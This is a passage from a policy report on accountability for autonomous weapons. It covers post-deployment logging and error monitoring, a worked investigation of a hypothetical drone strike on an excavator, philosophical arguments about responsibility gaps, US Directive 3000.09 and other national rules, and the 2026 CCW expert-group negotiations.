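Congress has since required the department to request enough money for the office to do its work. In June 2026, GAO found that the office was still analysing its workload and staffing. By the end of July, according to the Office of Senator Warren, the department had removed all of the office's unclassified annual reports from its website. Terrill (2026) reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* on 31 August that the department had stopped publishing them. If the office found fault with how operators of a new autonomous weapon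 were trained, as it did with the training of Patriot crews, the public might not find out.

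## Updates, investigations and accountability after use

Once the aircraft is in service, people can still find faults that the testers and examiners missed, but only if someone records how it performs and someone else studies the records. The AutoPractices Project recommends logging the whole targeting process, with more detail for higher-risk systems. It also suggests an equivalent of an airliner's "black box", which could be a network link that copies data to remote storage. The invented aircraft should also keep its own copy, because jamming would cut the link during the flights that investigators most need to understand.

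For each nomination, the log should contain the images, the software version, what the operator's screen displayed and for how long, the state of the radio link, and every command with the time it took effect. The toolkit also calls for a record of events as the people involved saw them. The operator and the commander could each write down what they believed at the time, preferably before they learn what the missile hit.

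Devitt suggests that a machine's logbook could compress uneventful stretches and draw attention to changes, lost sensors and uses of force. This would make a good summary for a busy commander, but investigators need the full log, because software that doesn't recognise a surrender may treat it as uneventful and compress the record of it.

Maintainers also have to record which parts and which software version each aircraft carries. Fitting a slightly different lens may change the error rate even if the software stays the same, so maintainers need to know that such repairs can affect recognition.

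### Comparing results with the tests

A data analyst then compares the aircraft's record with the testers' predictions. Suppose it has flown ten missions over areas with 40 civilian vehicles each. At the tested error rate of 1%, it should have nominated about 4 civilian vehicles. If it nominated 9, the analyst should report a problem, because chance alone would produce 9 or more in only about one in fifty such sets of missions.

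The analyst can easily undercount wrong nominations, because the log lists any that an operator lets through as attacks on armoured vehicles. If operators vetoed 7 of the 9 wrong nominations and she counts only vetoes, she will compare 7 with the expected 4. Chance produces 7 or more about one time in nine, so she may do nothing. Somebody therefore has to check what each missile hit, using pictures from another aircraft or reports from the ground.

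An alarm set at 9 errors would almost certainly reveal an error rate of 5%. But if the rate had only doubled to 2%, ten missions would trigger the alarm 41% of the time. The analyst should keep adding up the results over more missions, with a separate total for each type of vehicle. She needs statistics for this, and enough knowledge of vehicles to see that the errors all involve excavators.

### Deciding what an update requires

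Engineers will want to retrain the model with images from these missions. If they use the operators' decisions as labels, every excavator that an operator let the aircraft attack will enter the training data as a tank. The AutoPractices Project recommends "curated feedback", in which people review such data before engineers use it. It also advises against applying lessons from one setting directly to another.

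Testers can run the old and new versions on the same saved images and examine every case in which they disagree. An update might reduce the number of errors in 3,000 images from 45 to 11, but 6 of those 11 might be misclassified mobile cranes that the old version classified correctly. The lawyer would then have to see the update.

The update manager sorts changes by their possible effect on attacks, whatever the supplier calls them:

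| Change | Check before the next mission | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement camera of the same type | Maintainers compare its pictures with the old camera's | Head of maintenance |
| New type of camera | Testers repeat the recognition trials | Update manager |
| New layout of the operator's screen | Operators repeat missions with planted errors | Update manager, advised by a human factors specialist |
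| Retrained recognition model | Testers compare the versions for each type of vehicle | Update manager; also the lawyer if any type of error is new or more common |
| Lorries added as targets | Planners restate the purpose; testers and the lawyer start again | Officials who set the weapon's purpose |

Delaying an update can also lead to deaths if the old version has a known fault. The force then has to choose between flying the old version, flying a new one that nobody has fully tested, and not flying. Until the tests are finished, it may be safest to fly the old version only where there are no excavators.

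Some systems change without anyone installing an update. The AutoPractices Project expects systems to go through "tiny AI lifecycles" at the front, collecting data and retraining their models there. It asks users to document these changes and send the results back to testers. A unit that can't do this should switch the learning off.

### Suspending and retiring the weapon

Under the toolkit's proposal, a panel of military, legal, political and technical experts would compare results with the original risk assessment and document whether forces can keep using the system or should pause, update or discontinue it. Because panels take time to convene, one duty officer outside the unit should be able to ground every aircraft immediately, and only the panel should be able to lift the order.

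A commander may object that grounding the aircraft would leave her troops to face tanks without them, and the panel can sometimes allow limited use instead. If the software confuses excavators with tanks, the panel might allow flights over open water or require approval for every attack. If the stop command fails, the panel should ground all the aircraft, since no operator could stop a mistaken attack.

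Retiring a weapon makes sense when the enemy has learned to fool its software, when the supplier stops fixing it, or when nobody who understands its faults is left. The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS would let states keep weapons they can't use lawfully, but only for training and developing countermeasures. States would keep as few as possible and destroy them once they no longer need them for those purposes. States should keep a weapon's records after the weapon is gone, because the International Criminal Court's statute sets no time limit for prosecuting war crimes.

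### An excavator destroyed at 10:32

Suppose that the aircraft destroys an excavator in the valley and kills its driver. It was flying in the mode that attacks unless the operator objects. The commander had excluded the main road and the village, and had ordered a recall if the operator vetoed two of the first five nominations. An investigator from outside the unit reconstructs the morning:

| Time | Event | Record |
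|---|---|---|
| 08:50 | An intelligence officer notes that farmers are clearing ditches with excavators | Intelligence log |
| 09:40 | Staff brief the commander on 40 civilian vehicles but don't mention excavators | Briefing file; commander's note |
| 10:12 | The aircraft nominates a tank, and the operator lets the attack go ahead | Flight log; screen recording |
| 10:19 and 10:27 | The aircraft nominates a lorry and then a tractor; the operator vetoes and reports both | Flight log; radio recording |
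| 10:28 | Headquarters receives the second report, but nobody orders the recall | Headquarters log |
| 10:31 | The aircraft nominates the excavator; the video freezes for 35 of the next 60 seconds without a warning | Screen recording; radio-link data |
| 10:32 | The aircraft attacks | Flight log; pictures of the wreck |

The investigator first has to check that the clocks agree. If the headquarters clock was four minutes slow, the second report really arrived at 10:32, too late for a recall. She also has to confirm that nobody has altered the files and find out what each entry means. "Video displayed: 60 s" might mean that the video played for 60 seconds or only that its window was open for that long. The supplier's engineers can explain the format, but they shouldn't interpret the results, because their company may be at fault.

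She then tests four possible explanations:

| Explanation | Records she needs | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Data fault | Saved images, exact software version, training-data record, test results by vehicle type | The same version nominates the excavator again, and the training images include no such machines |
| Poor mission limit | Launch order, boundary, vehicle counts with their times, engineers' note, lawyer's conditions | The limits allowed a search where available information made errors likely |
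| Missed operator warning | Screen recording, commands, link data, radio recordings, training and shift records | Somebody received a clear warning in time to act and did nothing |
| Unlawful order | Text and recordings of all orders, including chat messages; rules of engagement; legal advice; interviews | Somebody ordered an attack on civilians, or told operators to ignore signs that a vehicle was civilian |

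In this case she finds a data fault, because the software nominates the excavator as a target every time she reruns it on the saved images. The mission limit was also poor, because the report of excavators never reached the commander. Headquarters missed the operator's warning. She finds no sign of an unlawful order, though a chat message telling operators to "stop vetoing" would have been one.

The screen recording also shows a fault in the supplier's timer, which kept running while the picture was frozen. The contract required 60 seconds of video before each attack, but the operator had only 25 seconds of moving video and needed about 40 to notice and identify a vehicle.

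For each failure, the investigator should then ask whether the driver would have survived without it. He almost certainly would have survived if headquarters had recalled the aircraft at 10:28. A correct timer would have given the operator another 35 seconds, but she might still have mistaken the excavator for a tank. If the report named only one cause, the other faults would remain for the next mission.

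### The responsibility gap

The records in this case lead to identifiable people. Some philosophers think that with more capable machines, an investigator could have perfect records and still find nobody whom it would be fair to blame. In 2004 Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, made the argument for learning machines in general:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible only for what they control, which means that they know the relevant facts and can choose what to do.
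2. The maker of an ordinary machine describes its behaviour in a manual. Users who follow the manual take over control and responsibility, but the maker remains responsible if the machine behaves differently.
3. A machine that keeps learning changes its own rules, so neither its maker nor its user can predict everything it will do.
4. Nobody therefore has enough control to be responsible for some of its actions.

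His examples include a lift that learns the traffic patterns in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. The third premise doesn't fit the invented aircraft, whose software stays the same between updates. The engineers' note about missing excavators serves as part of the aircraft's manual if the commander receives it. Without that note, her position would be closer to the one he describes.

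Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies the problem to war. He imagines an aircraft that knowingly bombs soldiers who are surrendering, for reasons of its own:

1. A way of fighting is just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths it causes, apart from occasional accidents.
2. The programmers are not responsible if they disclosed that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, or if they could neither predict nor control its choices.
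3. The commander is not responsible if the weapon really chooses its own targets, because her orders don't determine its choice.
4. The machine is not responsible, because it cannot suffer and so nobody can punish it.
5. Using such a weapon is therefore unethical.

Sparrow compares these machines to child soldiers, who can make decisions but can't bear full responsibility for them. He acknowledges that the autonomous weapons of his time were more like long-range artillery, whose users accept the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place. The invented aircraft is also more like artillery, because it has no reasons of its own. He thinks requiring human approval would avoid the problem of responsibility for a while, but that the problem would return if the person approving relied on information from a machine.

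*The Responsibility Gap and LAWS* (Oimann, 2023) surveys replies to the responsibility gap. One group of writers regards the weapon as a tool that carries out decisions people made earlier. This view is convincing for fixed software that people have tested, but less so for a weapon that rewrites its own rules.

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compare autonomous weapons to a bridge. Engineers must build it to a certain standard, and drivers must respect the weight limit. If they do and a once-in-a-century storm destroys the bridge, perhaps nobody is responsible. But suppose a ministry accepts four wrong nominations in ten missions, knowing that operators catch three in four. It has then accepted an average of one attack on a civilian vehicle every ten missions. Each attack may be an accident, but the officials who approved that figure are responsible for choosing it.

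Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the military chain of command solves Sparrow's problem. This works if the problem is how to divide responsibility among many people. Oimann distinguishes this "problem of many hands" from a true responsibility gap, because the group as a whole is still responsible even when nobody can fairly blame any one member.

In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose a "blank check": a person of high standing accepts responsibility in advance for what the machines do. Victims' families would then know who has to answer to them. But accepting responsibility gives that person no more control over the machines, so punishing them for the machines' mistakes could be as unfair as Sparrow fears.

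Dan Saxon thinks the recorders on autonomous drones could eventually make it easier to establish individual criminal responsibility. Oimann objects that tracing causes does not settle who is morally responsible. Investigators can establish from the headquarters log that nobody recalled the aircraft, but whether the duty officer deserves blame depends on what he knew and how many other messages he was handling.

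### When the nearest person takes the blame

People may also blame somebody who had very little control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this after the part of a car that protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. In a moral crumple zone, the operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a newspaper blamed the accident primarily on "human error" in a headline. But the plant's managers had ignored recurring trouble with clogged filters, and the control room's design made the fault hard to see.

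The operator of the invented aircraft is in a similar position. The flight log records to the second that she didn't press the veto button, but it omits the engineers' choice of images two years earlier. An investigator who reads only that log will find the operator's mistake first and may stop there. The AutoPractices Project therefore recommends tracking human decisions across the whole lifecycle.

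The project's test of human agency can also help assign blame fairly. The operator had a frozen picture and no warning, and so had neither the understanding nor the time to stop the attack. The duty officer had about four minutes and a working radio, so he may have had both.

Elish's idea does not excuse every operator. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a woman who was crossing a road in Arizona with her bicycle. Federal accident investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone, and they also criticised Uber's safety culture. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors brought no criminal charges against the company.

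Blaming the wrong person also makes the records less reliable. The AutoPractices toolkit warns that documentation does not reduce risk by itself and works best where people give honest feedback. If the army punishes this operator, others may stop reporting frozen screens.

### What commanders and states answer for

A commander who deliberately sends an autonomous aircraft to attack civilians is as guilty as if she had used artillery. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders also answer for their subordinates' war crimes if they failed to take necessary and reasonable steps to prevent them. Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* (2026) explains this doctrine but goes too far in concluding that no single actor can definitively be held responsible for what autonomous weapons do.

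Under Article 28 of the International Criminal Court's statute, commanders are liable if they knew, or should have known, that forces under their effective control were committing or about to commit crimes, and did not take the measures in their power to prevent or punish those crimes. This liability requires a subordinate who commits a crime, which an aircraft can't do. It would cover a commander who ignored operators' deliberate attacks on civilians, but not one whose software mistook an excavator for a tank.

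Prosecutors would have to charge the second commander with a crime of her own. The court's statute normally requires intent and knowledge, and carelessness with a briefing usually amounts to neither. *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, an article from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, draws on the legal scholar Neha Jain's survey of doctrines that might help. Courts developed some of them for people who direct others to do wrong.

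A state can be responsible for a violation even if no individual is guilty. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a party to a conflict is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces and may owe compensation if they break the law. If the ministry knew about the excavator problem and did nothing, the state could be in breach even if no court convicted anyone. According to an ICRC (2023) blog post, states also have a duty to prevent and suppress violations.

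Compensation may not satisfy the driver's family. A Human Rights Watch report, as summarised by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, found obstacles to both criminal and civil liability for fully autonomous weapons. The report argues that even a successful case might not deter future harm or give victims a sense of justice. Ordinary weapons raise the same difficulty. After American forces bombed the hospital in Kunduz, US Central Command found that some personnel had broken the law of armed conflict, but did not consider this a war crime because it was unintentional. Sixteen people faced disciplinary or administrative measures, and none stood trial.

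Assigning roles beforehand makes all these inquiries easier, because it establishes who had a duty to do what. If the launch order required the duty officer to recall the aircraft after two vetoes, he can't claim it was somebody else's job. Devitt's advance directives would give lawyers a similar document to examine after an incident, though she accepts that it might not explain everything the machine did.

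A written role doesn't prove guilt, because it doesn't show that the duty officer read the second report, could have acted on it or intended harm. By Devitt's conditions, he is not morally responsible if he was coerced or could not have foreseen the result. The document may also give someone an impossible task, such as identifying an excavator in 25 seconds, or leave out an official who quietly told operators to stop vetoing. SIPRI's *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* notes that policy debates have paid little attention to how people would be held responsible in practice. The army can correct the timer, retrain the model and make sure that reports of excavators reach the commander without waiting for that debate.

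## How national rules define the roles

The launch order told the duty officer to recall the aircraft after two vetoes. Without that instruction, the investigator would have had to look for his duty in national rules. She would want to know which roles the rules name, what each person must do, how competent that person must be, who checks the work and who can grant exceptions. The United States has published the fullest answers to these questions, while most governments have published only partial ones.

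### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original version in 2012, calls it the first major update since then. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who explained it to reporters, called it "not a major policy change". According to Breaking Defense (2023), he added that it sets requirements but prohibits no particular weapon.

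The directive requires designers to enable commanders and operators to "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't define "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service (2026) cites a 2018 government paper that called the word flexible, because the right level differs between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of one weapon. Judgement covers decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and doesn't require controlling it by hand, so careful limits set before launch might meet the requirement.

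A weapon counts as autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets" without further intervention, even if an operator can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon is "intended" to engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Such a group could be a particular formation of tanks, but not a model of tank. The Chair of the Geneva talks made much the same distinction.

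One definition depends on what a weapon can do and the other on its intended use. The directive avoids the puzzle of the Bullfrog's software lock by exempting a weapon from senior review if officials intend to use it only as a semi-autonomous weapon. This rule is easier to apply but relies heavily on a statement of intent. Officials must document that statement, so an auditor can at least review it.

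The directive doesn't cover mines, cyber tools or systems that aren't weapons, so software that only proposes targets can fall outside it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that such software, which combines sensor data and selects what to strike, should itself count as a weapon system. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* recommends keeping the existing categories but tightening their definitions, because people routinely confuse them.

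### Two senior reviews

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before forces start using it. A working group of lawyers, testers, engineers and military staff supports them.

| | Before development | Before use |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
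| Human judgement | The design allows for it | Demonstrations show that the interface, doctrine and training allow for it |
| Tests | Plans exist | Testers have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions, including enemy action |
| Faults | The design makes failures less likely and less harmful | Engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly, and somebody monitors changes in its surroundings, data and use |
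| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

The hypothetical aircraft would need both reviews even if its unit promised to use only the version that waits for approval, because the requirement also covers weapons with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes.

Some autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior reviews. The main exemption covers weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against very fast or very numerous attacks, as long as an operator supervises them and they target equipment. A new system like Patriot, defending a base against missiles, would probably qualify, even though Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. Exempt weapons must still meet the directive's testing and training requirements.

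The reviewers don't have to apply a particular error rate. The directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and gives no figure for "acceptable". However, the under secretary for research and engineering oversees work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability.

A modified weapon needs new reviews if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from what the officials approved. Adding lorries to the target list would clearly require new reviews. Retraining a model that then mistakenly starts to nominate mobile cranes as targets might not, and the directive doesn't specify how many new errors would make a substantial difference.

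### Testing, training and waivers

The armed services do most of the remaining work, including designing and testing the weapon, arranging the legal review and training its users. DOT&E, the test office that lost about half its staff in 2025, judges whether the programmes it oversees were tested rigorously. It also sets standards for collecting data once a weapon is in use. The under secretary for research and engineering maintains a certification process for testers.

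The services must also certify that operators "have been trained" in the system's capabilities, doctrine and tactics. The directive sets no pass mark or expiry date for the certificate, so an operator can meet this requirement by attending a course. Operator A in the sample assessment, who never used her veto, could be certified. Commanders must also understand a weapon's limits, and the services must review commanders' training "periodically", but the directive doesn't require commanders to be certified.

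The directive doesn't describe what a legal reviewer needs to know about software. It also doesn't assign anyone to investigate a suspect strike. Other rules, such as those of the department's law-of-war programme, cover these investigations.

The vice chairman or any of the three under secretaries may ask the deputy secretary of defence to waive the senior reviews "in cases of urgent military need". A waiver does not remove the separate duties to test the weapon and train its operators. But the directive does not define urgency or limit how long a waiver lasts, and the official asking for one may be someone who would otherwise have had to review the weapon.

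Congress has since added an outside check. The defence authorisation act for 2026 requires the department to notify Congress of waivers, and an earlier act requires annual reports until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons the department approves and deploys.

### The overdue revision

On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it annually after that. *DoW Issuances*, a list published under the department's newer name, Department of War, still showed the 2023 text on 13 August, with no changes recorded. No news of a new version had appeared by 2 December, so the 2023 directive was probably still in force, though the department could have replaced it without an announcement. The law requires the secretary to tell congressional committees about any change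 within 30 days, but that notice may not become public.

The Pentagon has already revised its doctrine on how American forces choose targets this way, and approved the new version in April 2026 without disclosing it. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, quotes the doctrine, which foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". According to the doctrine, the speed of future warfare may even require "completely autonomous systems". It calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but doesn't provide them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. If that is the policy, it is stricter than the 2023 directive, which allows officials to approve weapons that select and attack targets by themselves.

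Congress may write the directive's central phrase into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, a Senate committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" and "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". The bill was apparently still pending in mid-November, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Enacting it would make the phrase harder for a future secretary to drop but would leave it undefined.

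The directive makes the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office responsible for issuing guidance on testing AI in weapons. The Pentagon renamed it the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office*. An audit described in UA.News' *GAO* found that the office's responsible-AI unit had filled only 3 of its 10 authorised posts by February. The directive also requires AI weapons to follow the department's responsible-AI strategy, but by April the department had yet to complete 29 of the strategy's 64 actions.

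The auditors also surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of them said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's responsible-AI tenets. Three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. The sample is small, some projects were at an early stage, and not all were weapons, so these results can't be generalized to all autonomous weapons.

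The planned Autonomous Warfare Command, a new four-star headquarters (C4ISRNET, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*, 2026), may eventually define some of the missing skills. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that on 30 November the command's project team received instructions to direct the services on career fields for robotics by 4 December. A career field can include entry requirements, courses and examinations. If these cover recognising a weapon's mistakes, they could help define what "have been trained" means.

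### Britain, Australia and the Netherlands

In November 2024, Britain's Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, a rulebook that covers all military AI, from office software to weapons. Each of the ministry's main organisations appoints a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who is accountable for how its projects follow the ministry's ethical principles. Project teams assess the ethical risks of what they are building and refer more serious ones to more senior people. In a 2022 policy paper, Britain rejected weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human involvement" throughout their lives.

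An investigator in Britain would therefore have a named officer to start with. But an officer who oversees every AI project in a large organisation may know little about any one aircraft. The rulebook is too general to specify how many seconds the aircraft's operator needs or how many planted errors she must catch.

In a 2019 paper for the Geneva talks, Australia described its "system of control" as a series of layers, including the legal framework, design, testing, training and certification, the limits for a particular operation and an evaluation afterwards. In this system, as in the nine-stage lifecycle, no one person controls a weapon. Because the paper is an explanation for other governments of how the Australian forces work and gives no orders, it has more detail about the kinds of work than about the people who do them. A task can therefore be lost between two layers, as the report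 of excavators was.

The Dutch government accepts the term "meaningful human control" and has set out its views in replies to two expert reports, from 2015 and 2021. Under its policy, a person must make an informed decision to use the weapon and can exercise part of the control while planning the attack, a position Amoroso and Tamburrini criticised. A standing committee reviews new weapons for the ministry. Dutch policy is therefore clearest about the commander and the legal reviewer, and it leaves the operator's skills to the armed forces.

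### China and Russia

China has published diplomatic positions on autonomous weapons but no comparable instructions for its own forces. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, it listed five features of lethal autonomous weapons: they are lethal, they work without human intervention from start to finish, nobody can stop them, their effects are indiscriminate, and they can learn to do more than their makers expected. If a weapon must have all five to count, the invented aircraft doesn't qualify, because its operator can recall it and its software stays the same between updates. In later papers, China calls for human control of military AI but doesn't specify who in the armed forces should exercise it.

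Russia argues in its papers that each state should choose its own forms of human control. It does name one role, the official who gives the weapon its mission and orders its use, and it holds that official responsible. It isn't public how the official learns about the weapon's error rates or who checks that he has.

Both governments may have rules for their forces that they haven't published. An army that uses such weapons presumably has manuals, courses and orders for them, but outsiders can't inspect these. The United States also keeps part of its practice secret. Its new targeting doctrine is unpublished, and NSPM-11 provides for a classified annex.

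| Country | Roles named | Main duties | Competence | Who checks | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Senior officials, services, test office, commanders, operators | Approve, test, train, and use with care | Trained operators; no pass mark | Senior reviewers and the test office | Deputy secretary can waive the senior reviews |
| United Kingdom | Responsible AI Senior Officers, project teams | Assess ethical risks and refer serious ones upwards | General; nothing for a particular weapon | The responsible officers and more senior officials | Senior officials decide on riskier projects |
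| Australia | Mostly stages of work | Apply controls at each stage | Training and certification; no published standard | Legal reviewers; evaluation after use | Silent |
| Netherlands | Commander, review committee | Make an informed decision; review new weapons | Silent on operators | Review committee | Silent |
| China | None in particular | Keep weapons under human control | Silent | Silent | Silent |
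| Russia | Official who orders the mission | Take responsibility for its use | Silent | Silent | Left to each state |

### Why the wording stays general

A national rule has to cover very different weapons. A rule requiring 60 seconds of video before each attack would give the operator of the invented aircraft too little video, yet it would make a ship's defence against incoming missiles useless.

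Armed forces also want flexibility because they don't know how their enemies will fight. The American targeting doctrine cites adversaries' progress in AI as one reason American forces may need more autonomy. A government that published precise limits would also tell the enemy how long an operator may hesitate, or what an aircraft does when its radio fails.

Authority is divided as well. Directive 3000.09 assigns duties to officials and groups of officials in twelve entries. The policy office can require the Navy to train its operators, but the Navy writes the course, and other offices set standards for testing and acquisition. These offices and the services can all accept "appropriate levels of human judgment" more easily than a number that one service would find too strict and another too lax. The new command may make agreement harder because it is seeking some powers that only the services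 now have.

Policymakers also lack some of the knowledge they need to be precise. They can't list the errors that operators must recognise if only a weapon's supplier knows them.

### When a supplier wants to set the terms

A supplier may try to use its knowledge to control how forces operate its product. Suppose that the company behind the invented aircraft licensed its software only for the version that waits for approval. Its contract would then define the operator's role more exactly than any of the national policies do. The company might have a good reason, since it knows better than anyone what errors the software makes. But its managers are unelected, don't answer for the country's defence, and might change the terms during a war. If they could also switch the software off remotely, troops who relied on the aircraft would be in danger.

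NSPM-11 favors the government over companies. Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that American forces depend on. A company may not materially change such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against these policies. Agencies can make exceptions for up to a year but must report each one to the president's advisers within 30 days. Directive 3000.09 sets no such time limit for waiving the reviews of an autonomous weapon.

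Nguyen and Horowitz write in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the order to end contracts is largely considered a response to the Pentagon's legal battle with the AI company Anthropic. By about 1 October, a US appeals court had upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of the company, according to a C4ISRNET headline. The memorandum names no company or disputed use, so it does not show what part autonomous weapons played in the dispute.

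The ban on unapproved changes would help the update manager, because a supplier could no longer retrain the recognition model without telling her. The ban on preventing use clearly covers a remote off switch, but it might also cover a licence that forbids attacks without human approval. If it does, a supplier that knows about the excavators can warn the ministry but can't require anyone to act on the warning. The ministry would then need to require such warnings in the contract and make a particular official responsible for answering them.

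### Whether anyone can audit a general standard

The best argument for general wording is that it lasts. The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" has been in American policy since 2012, while the technology has changed a great deal. A detailed rule from that year might have regulated radar-guided missiles closely and missed software that learns from images. General duties also apply in situations that nobody foresaw. A commander with a checklist may do only what it lists, but one who has to take "appropriate care" is also responsible for precautions that a checklist would have left out.

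Such wording is hard to audit, though. An auditor can check whether three officials signed an approval and whether a lawyer completed a review, but the standard gives her no way to determine whether an operator who has 60 seconds and needs 90 is exercising an "appropriate" level of judgement. The service that owns the weapon will say that the level is appropriate, and she will have no figure to contradict it.

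When it wants to, the Pentagon writes rules that people can check. In October 2026 it set out to speed up the use of weapons against drones, and The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* reproduces the announcement. Lawyers should generally finish their reviews within 10 days of receiving the information they need. Every barrier to approval must have a designated owner and a timeline, and anyone who refuses a request must document the reasons. The announcement mentions no duty to give reasons for approving a request, so a busy official may find it easier to approve than to refuse.

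A Pentagon instruction on software that took effect in September 2026 is similarly concrete, requiring a record that an auditor can ask to see. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, teams that use AI to write software must record the models, versions and significant datasets involved, and a person must approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions.

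A government could keep the general phrase and require numbers for each weapon. Under Directive 3000.09, the senior reviewers already have to verify that training and interfaces "have been demonstrated" to allow human judgement. The approval file could record how many seconds trained operators needed in that demonstration, how many planted errors they stopped, and which vehicles the software confused with armour, along with who can recall the aircraft and when the approval expires. The figures could stay secret, as long as an inspector with the right clearance could read them. For the invented aircraft, the file would show 60 seconds in the contract and 90 in the simulator, and a reviewer who signed it would have to explain why.

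## Why international talks have not settled the roles

An international agreement could oblige every government to keep such a file and to name the people who answer for it. The CCW's expert group met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 to agree on "a set of elements of an instrument", meaning the contents of a possible agreement whose legal status was not settled. In the report they adopted on 4 September 2026, states accepted that control and human judgement are necessary, but they agreed on less about how people should exercise them than the group's draft had contained nine months earlier.

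### From the December draft to the September report

The draft of 18 December 2025 by the GGE on LAWS mentions only a few roles: "human operators", "personnel" and those in "the responsible chain of command". It recommends that states give them guidance, training and understandable interfaces. Under the draft, trained people should know what the weapon's autonomous functions can and can't do in the circumstances they expect. This is a loose standard of competence, but the draft doesn't specify who should check that people meet it. Nearly all of this is advice, because the clauses on control, testing, training and interfaces use "should". "Must" appears mainly in clauses on accountability, violations and investigations.

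The group's Chair and many delegations described the final text at a preparatory meeting the following week. Their statements appear in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an unofficial automatic transcript that is more reliable for substance than for exact wording. Human Rights Watch published its own account of the cuts.

| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Report of September 2026 | Who described the result |
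|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement and control | Needed to comply with international law, in particular IHL | Kept, but only for the law that applies in armed conflict | The Chair; Human Rights Watch |
| Unpredictable effects | No use if people can't anticipate and limit the effects of an attack | Removed | ICRC; Brazil |
| Mission limits | The system can't change them significantly without a person | Removed | France; Norway |
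| Lifecycle | Control at every stage, including design and development | Measures for various stages; no mention of design and development | The Chair; Human Rights Watch |
| Legal review | For new weapons and for significant modifications | No review of modifications | France; Ireland |
| Testing | Tests and evaluation, with realistic simulations | Weakened; technical details of tests missing | France |
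| Ethics | "Due regard" for ethical considerations | Removed | Human Rights Watch; Ireland |
| Accountability | Stays with people; states investigate incidents | Principle kept; little on how to apply it | ICRC; France |
| Chain of command, training, interfaces | Required or recommended | Probably kept | No delegation listed them among the losses |

The dropped clause on mission limits would have mattered to the commander of the hypothetical aircraft, who moved the boundary to keep the aircraft away from a village. Under the December draft, the software should not have been able to redraw that boundary by itself. Negotiators may have removed the clause in the final hours. According to an unofficial UN transcript, Türkiye was still stating its understanding of a paragraph on mission parameters on the afternoon before the group adopted the report.

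Negotiators also cut the requirements of predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, which had been in the Chair's draft of July 2026. Brazil told the preparatory meeting that all earlier versions had referred to reliability, predictability and traceability, but the December draft contained none of the four requirements. Compared with that draft, the group failed to add the requirements rather than giving them up.

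A small change of verb affects the roles more directly. In December, states were to ensure, through testing and training, that a weapon's capabilities and limits "are understood". According to another unofficial UN transcript, the Chair told delegates on 3 September that understanding is difficult to ensure, so his new draft required only that it be possible. He described the adopted report in the same way. The engineers' note about missing excavators would help meet this weaker requirement even if nobody on the commander's staff had read it.

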